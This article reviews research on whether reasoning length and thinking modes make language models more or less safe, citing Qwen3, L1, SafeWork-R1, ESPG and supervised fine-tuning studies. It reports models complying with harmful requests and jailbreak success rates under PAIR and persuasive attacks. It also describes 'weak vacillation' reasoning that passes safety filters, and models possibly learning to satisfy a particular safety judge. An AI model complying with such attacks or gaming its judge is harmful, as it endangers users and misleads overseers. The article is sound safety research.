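Users of Qwen3 can turn its thinking mode on or off without changing the model's weights. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) used this switch to test four sizes of the model on 1,636 harmful requests from two public safety benchmarks, Sorry-Bench and AILuminate. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged one response to each request, scoring the reasoning and the final answer separately.

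| Model size (parameters) | Unsafe answers, thinking off | Unsafe answers, thinking on | Unsafe reasoning, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 47.1% | 52.8% | 43.2% |
| 1.7 billion | 31.7% | 40.8% | 33.4% |
| 4 billion | 16.4% | 18.9% | 17.2% |
| 8 billion | 18.3% | 20.0% | 15.5% |

The increase in unsafe answers was statistically significant for the three smaller models. For the largest model, the p-value was 0.054, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

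The gap at that size was larger with other judges. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier, labelled 3.6% of the 8-billion-parameter model's AILuminate responses unsafe with thinking off and 9.1% with it on. By the ratings of Sorry-Bench's own judge, the model complied with 37.1% of requests with thinking off and 58.6% with it on. If these judges also rated the reasoning, harmful text there may explain part of the larger gap. *Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) also compared the two modes of the 8-billion-parameter model. On questions about deception, the model's safety score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.90 with thinking off and 0.71 with it on.

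Harmful reasoning does not always lead to a harmful answer. When Latif and colleagues counted a response as unsafe if its reasoning or its answer was harmful, switching thinking on raised the unsafe rate by 5.2 to 13.4 percentage points. Their figures imply that about 4% to 5% of all responses combined harmful reasoning with a safe or missing answer. With thinking off, there is no reasoning to judge, so switching it on can only increase the number of these responses. The rise in unsafe answers alone is therefore better evidence that reasoning changed the model's decisions. Harmful reasoning still matters in open models because users can read it.

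Both modes used the same weights, so differences in training data between two models cannot explain these results. But Qwen3 may have learned to refuse more reliably in one mode than in the other. The results also compare no reasoning with the model's usual amount, so they do not imply that halving the reasoning would halve the extra risk.

Comparisons between separate models provide even weaker evidence. Among the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 models, the final reasoning model gave unsafe answers to 7.6% of Sorry-Bench requests and 15.3% of AILuminate requests, compared with 3.9% and 9.8% for its non-reasoning counterpart. Both came from the same base model, but their developers trained them with different data and objectives. The gaps were larger after supervised fine-tuning, at 8.9% against 3.0% on Sorry-Bench and 13.8% against 4.8% on AILuminate, so the later reinforcement learning did not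 create them.

### Requesting more reasoning made safety-trained models safer

Balaji, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models*, found that models became safer when they reasoned longer. They started from L1 models with 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, which are built to reason for a number of tokens stated in the prompt. They trained them on safety prompts with randomly chosen targets of up to 4,000 tokens. The reward combined the output of the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 with L1's penalty for missing the target.

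In tests with targets of 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 3,600 tokens, both models became safer as the requested length increased. The tests used only 60 prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, with one response to each. At a safety rate of 40%, the standard error is about 6 percentage points, so small differences between neighbouring targets could be due to chance. Llama Guard 3 also judged the results, so the models may have learned to satisfy this judge in particular.

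Changing the target while keeping the weights fixed shows the effect of asking this model for more reasoning, which is closer to switching reasoning on than to comparing two training runs. It does not show that training with a length penalty made the model safer, because there was no version with the same safety training and no length penalty.

Longer reasoning did not fully compensate for lower numerical precision. Balaji and colleagues also stored the weights at 8-bit instead of 16-bit precision, which made the models faster. With a 2,048-token target, the smaller 8-bit model scored 1.4% lower for safety than the 16-bit version did with 1,024 tokens. It also took 19 seconds instead of 15, because the extra reasoning added more time than the lower precision saved.

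The results from Qwen3 and L1 are compatible. A model may be safer with no reasoning than with a short chain of thought, yet improve again as that chain gets longer. The training also differed, since Balaji and colleagues rewarded safe responses across the whole range of target lengths. Longer reasoning may help a model that has learned to check for harm as it reasons, but a model that mainly learned to complete tasks may use the extra reasoning to find a way to comply with a harmful request.

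### Length terms alongside safety rewards

Shanghai AI Lab (2025), in *SafeWork-R1*, argues that efficient reasoning improves safety. SafeWork-R1 is a 72-billion-parameter model that handles text and images. One stage of its training adjusts GRPO-style advantages in favour of shorter responses, using a method called Conditional Advantage for Length-based Estimation (CALE). CALE sorts the responses to a prompt by length, divides them into a shorter and a longer half, and adds the following amount to each advantage:

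$$\Psi_i=\begin{cases}+\dfrac{\alpha}{2}\,\bar R_{\text{long}} & \text{for a response in the shorter half}\\[6pt]-\dfrac{\alpha}{2}\,R_i & \text{for a response in the longer half}\end{cases}$$

Here $R_i$ is the response's reward and $\bar R_{\text{long}}$ is the average reward of the longer half. With $\alpha$ set to 0.05, if four correct responses each have a reward of 1, the shorter two gain 0.025 and the longer two lose 0.025. If all four are wrong and have a reward of 0, nothing changes, so the method does not push the model towards short wrong answers on problems it cannot solve.

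A short wrong response also gains 0.025 if both long ones are correct, but its advantage before the adjustment is −0.5, so training still makes it much less likely. The developers combined CALE with Arora and Zanette's length penalty at a typical strength of 0.1.

Both length terms applied only to general tasks. Safety and value prompts used standard GRPO with rewards from trained judges. Any safety benefit from the length terms must therefore have carried over from the general tasks, much as refusals became shorter after the length penalty on mathematics.

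The developers compared models trained with and without the efficiency objective, which is the right comparison for their claim. They report that the efficient model did better on safety and value benchmarks, but they show this only in a chart and do not state the size of the gain. The chart compares safety scores and does not show whether the reasoning on those prompts became shorter. SafeWork-R1's average safety rate on four benchmarks was 89.2%, compared with 63.4% for its base model, but that improvement came from the whole training process.

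To explain the effect, the developers looked for points in the text where the model's internal activations carried the most information about a safe reference answer. In a 7-billion-parameter version, efficiency training made words such as "avoid" and "remember" more common at these points and words such as "however" and "but" less common, which fits the idea that the model hesitated less. But a model that became more cautious for another reason might also use more warning words, so the word counts do not show that shorter reasoning caused the improvement.

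In *IntentionReasoner*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a guard model, which screens requests before they reach a chatbot. The model reasons about the user's intention, labels the request and, if necessary, rewrites it to remove the harmful part. Its GRPO reward is an unweighted sum of terms for format, correct labelling, safety of the rewritten request, usefulness and length.

Most of the length term applies to the rewritten request. A 20-token request can grow to 60 tokens without losing reward, and a 200-token request can grow to 300. The rest of the term favours shorter responses, giving the shortest in a group 0.2 points more than the longest. Average response length stayed between 200 and 300 tokens during training with this term, but grew to between 500 and 550 without it.

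The term therefore controlled length, but Shen and colleagues did not compare the safety of the two versions. They compared the final guard model with a version trained only by supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning improved detection of harmful requests, but attacks succeeded slightly more often at the two smaller model sizes (3.6% instead of 2.8%, and 5.4% instead of 4.6%). These differences reflect all five reward terms, so they are not evidence for or against shorter reasoning.

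### Similar shortening, different safety

Responses can also get shorter during safety training that has no length term. Latif and colleagues saw this when they tried to make VibeThinker-3B, a small open reasoning model, safer. They compared GRPO with evolution strategies, a gradient-free method. At each step, this method creates 30 copies of the model with small random changes to the weights, scores each copy on 10 prompts, and moves the model towards the changes that scored well.

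Their own method, ESPG, adds an anchor that pulls the weights back towards their starting values:

$$w_{\text{new}}=w+\eta\,\big(d-\lambda\,(w-w_0)\big)$$

Here $w$ is the current weights, $w_0$ is the starting weights, $d$ is the direction computed from the scores, $\eta$ is the step size, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the anchor. With the values used, the anchor removes 0.5% of the distance from the starting weights at every step, so slightly less than half of the first update remains after 150 steps. The version without the anchor was otherwise identical.

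All three methods used the same reward. For a harmful request, three quarters of the reward depended on the safety of the final answer and one quarter on the safety of the reasoning. A full refusal after highly harmful reasoning would therefore score 0.75 instead of 1. Responses to harmless requests earned a reward for helpfulness, and a response with no final answer earned 0. During training, the model had a system prompt with instructions to consider safety in its reasoning and refuse harmful requests. The researchers removed this prompt for the final test, which used 200 harmful requests with eight responses each.

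The next table gives average response length, including reasoning, over the first 20 and last 20 of 300 training steps. The unsafe rate counts harmful help anywhere in the response, including the reasoning.

| Method | Tokens, first steps | Tokens, last steps | Unsafe rate in the final test | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 15.4% | – |
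| Evolution strategies | 798 | 587 | 13.8% | −1.7 (−3.9 to +0.4) |
| ESPG | 794 | 612 | 9.9% | −5.5 (−7.6 to −3.5) |
| GRPO | 748 | 793 | 15.2% | −0.2 (−1.9 to +1.6) |

Evolution strategies shortened responses by 26% without the anchor and by 23% with it. Only the anchored version clearly improved safety, and its unsafe rate was 3.8 percentage points lower than the unanchored version's (interval 1.6 to 6.1). If shortening alone were enough to improve safety, the unanchored version should have improved about as much.

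Shortening might still have contributed to the results. Latif and colleagues do not claim that it caused any of them, and they did not test ESPG with a minimum length, which could have shown whether it works without shortening. The lengths also do not describe the tested models exactly. The final lengths come from steps 281 to 300, but the tested models come from step 150. The researchers also measured length on training prompts with the safety instructions, but tested the models without those instructions.

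Safety training can shorten reasoning as a side effect. Suppose that after each sentence of reasoning about a harmful request, a model has a 6% chance of settling on a refusal and a 2% chance of settling on compliance, and it stops reasoning once it settles. It complies with 25% of requests and averages 12.5 sentences of reasoning. If training raises the chance of settling on a refusal to 14%, the model complies with 12.5% of requests and averages 6.25 sentences. But doubling both of the original chances also shortens the reasoning to 6.25 sentences, and the model still complies with 25% of requests. In this example, safety depends on the ratio of the two chances, which can't be determined from length alone.

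The comparison with GRPO is weaker evidence about length because GRPO was trained on different data. It used 1,000 prompts, 80% of them harmful, while the other two methods used 30, half of them harmful. GRPO had failed to learn from the smaller set. Latif and colleagues suggest that the safety instructions often made all eight responses to a prompt equally good, so their advantages were zero. They did not measure how often this happened.

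The evidence for ESPG also has limits. Each method had only one training run, and Claude Opus 4.8 judged both the training responses and the final test. The researchers had already seen results on the same 200 test requests in earlier versions of the experiment. They did not measure over-refusal, so part of the gain could have come from needless refusals. ESPG kept 92.5% accuracy on 200 maths problems, compared with 93.0% before training, while GRPO fell to 88.0%.

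Testing with one response per request also gave inconsistent results. The GRPO model was less safe than the original model in one of two earlier rounds and safer in the other, so the researchers sampled eight responses per request in the main test.

### Why sorting by length can mislead

Sorting responses by length takes no extra training, but it often mixes different kinds of request. The same problem distorts pooled correlations between length and reward. Suppose a model gives 300-token responses to 100 obviously harmful requests, and 5% are unsafe. It gives 900-token responses to 100 ambiguous requests, and 25% are unsafe. The long responses are five times as likely to be unsafe, even if length doesn't affect safety for either kind of request.

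Comparing several responses to the same request removes this problem, but refusals are short, so unsafe responses may be longer because they are unsafe. Measuring only the length of the reasoning helps, but a model that has decided to comply may also use its reasoning to plan a detailed answer.

Unfinished responses can instead make longer reasoning look safer. In Latif and colleagues' broader survey of models, VibeThinker-3B often repeated itself in its reasoning until it ran out of tokens. On AILuminate, 435 of its 1,200 responses never reached a final answer. Their median length was about 58,000 characters, compared with 4,300 for the finished responses. Of the answers the model did give, 18.3% were unsafe. Counting the missing answers as safe would lower the rate to 11.7% and make the longest responses look perfectly safe, although the model had not refused anything.

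The repetition came largely from always choosing the most likely next token. In a separate test where the researchers sampled tokens at random instead, the same model finished 97% of its responses. Anyone comparing responses by length should therefore report how many reached an answer, and count missing answers separately from refusals.

### What the reasoning contains

Supervised fine-tuning lets researchers choose the reasoning a model learns from. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Loye and colleagues, 2025) used it to compare long and short safety reasoning in four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each training set had 1,000 safe responses to harmful requests and 100 responses to harmless ones. The long reasoning came from DeepSeek-R1 and the short reasoning from GPT-4o. Another version used a reasoning template that checked the request against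 eight fixed categories of harm, and another left the reasoning empty and followed it with a standard refusal.

The table averages the results over the four models. Attack success covers plain harmful questions, persuasive rewordings and PAIR attacks.

| Safety reasoning in the training data | Attack success, average | Attack success, range across models | Over-refusal, average |
|---|---|---|---|
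| No safety training | 58.8% | 52.0–63.3% | 2.0% |
| Long, with DeepSeek-R1's default prompt | 40.8% | 31.3–58.0% | 1.9% |
| Long, with an improved prompt | 5.7% | 3.3–6.7% | 7.5% |
| Short | 6.8% | 1.3–12.7% | 6.9% |
| Template | 4.2% | 2.7–7.3% | 9.4% |
| Empty | 31.5% | 1.3–63.3% | 4.8% |

Short reasoning worked about as well as the improved long reasoning. Removing the reasoning entirely almost eliminated successful attacks on Qwen3-14B but left a 7-billion-parameter model as vulnerable as before. It also sometimes damaged other abilities, reducing one 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a 500-problem maths benchmark from 92.2% to 52.2%.

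The two kinds of long reasoning differed far more from each other than the improved version did from the short one. Zhang and colleagues trace much of this difference to a pattern they call weak vacillation, in which a model rejects the harmful core of a request but considers going along with its framing, for example by playing a character the user asked for. Such reasoning contains nothing harmful in itself, so a safety filter left it in, and its share of the training examples rose from 33% to 66% after filtering.

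To test the effect of weak vacillation, researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on data that contained it but none of the other risky patterns they had identified. Attacks still succeeded about 45% of the time. Removing weak vacillation as well lowered the rate to 21%. This supports the worry that extra reasoning can lead a model towards compliance, but the cause is a particular kind of reasoning, not the number of tokens.

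The comparison between short and long reasoning does not isolate length either, because different models wrote the examples. Attack success on the 7-billion-parameter model was 7.3% when GPT-4o wrote the short reasoning and 14.7% when Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote it. Each attack method used only 50 harmful questions, so differences of a few percentage points are uncertain. The study did not include reinforcement learning, in which a model would have to discover useful safety reasoning for itself.

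Jia and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on prompts from a safety dataset, with rewards from a general reward model. Its average safety score on one benchmark rose from 0.37 to 0.78, and its maths accuracy did not fall. They then ran the original and trained models on the same passages of reasoning and measured each model's uncertainty about the next token after words such as "wait" and "alternatively". Average uncertainty fell from 0.24 to 0.09 bits on harmful requests but barely changed on maths problems, from 3.12 to 3.00 bits. A difference in response length cannot explain the drop on harmful requests, because both models processed the same text.
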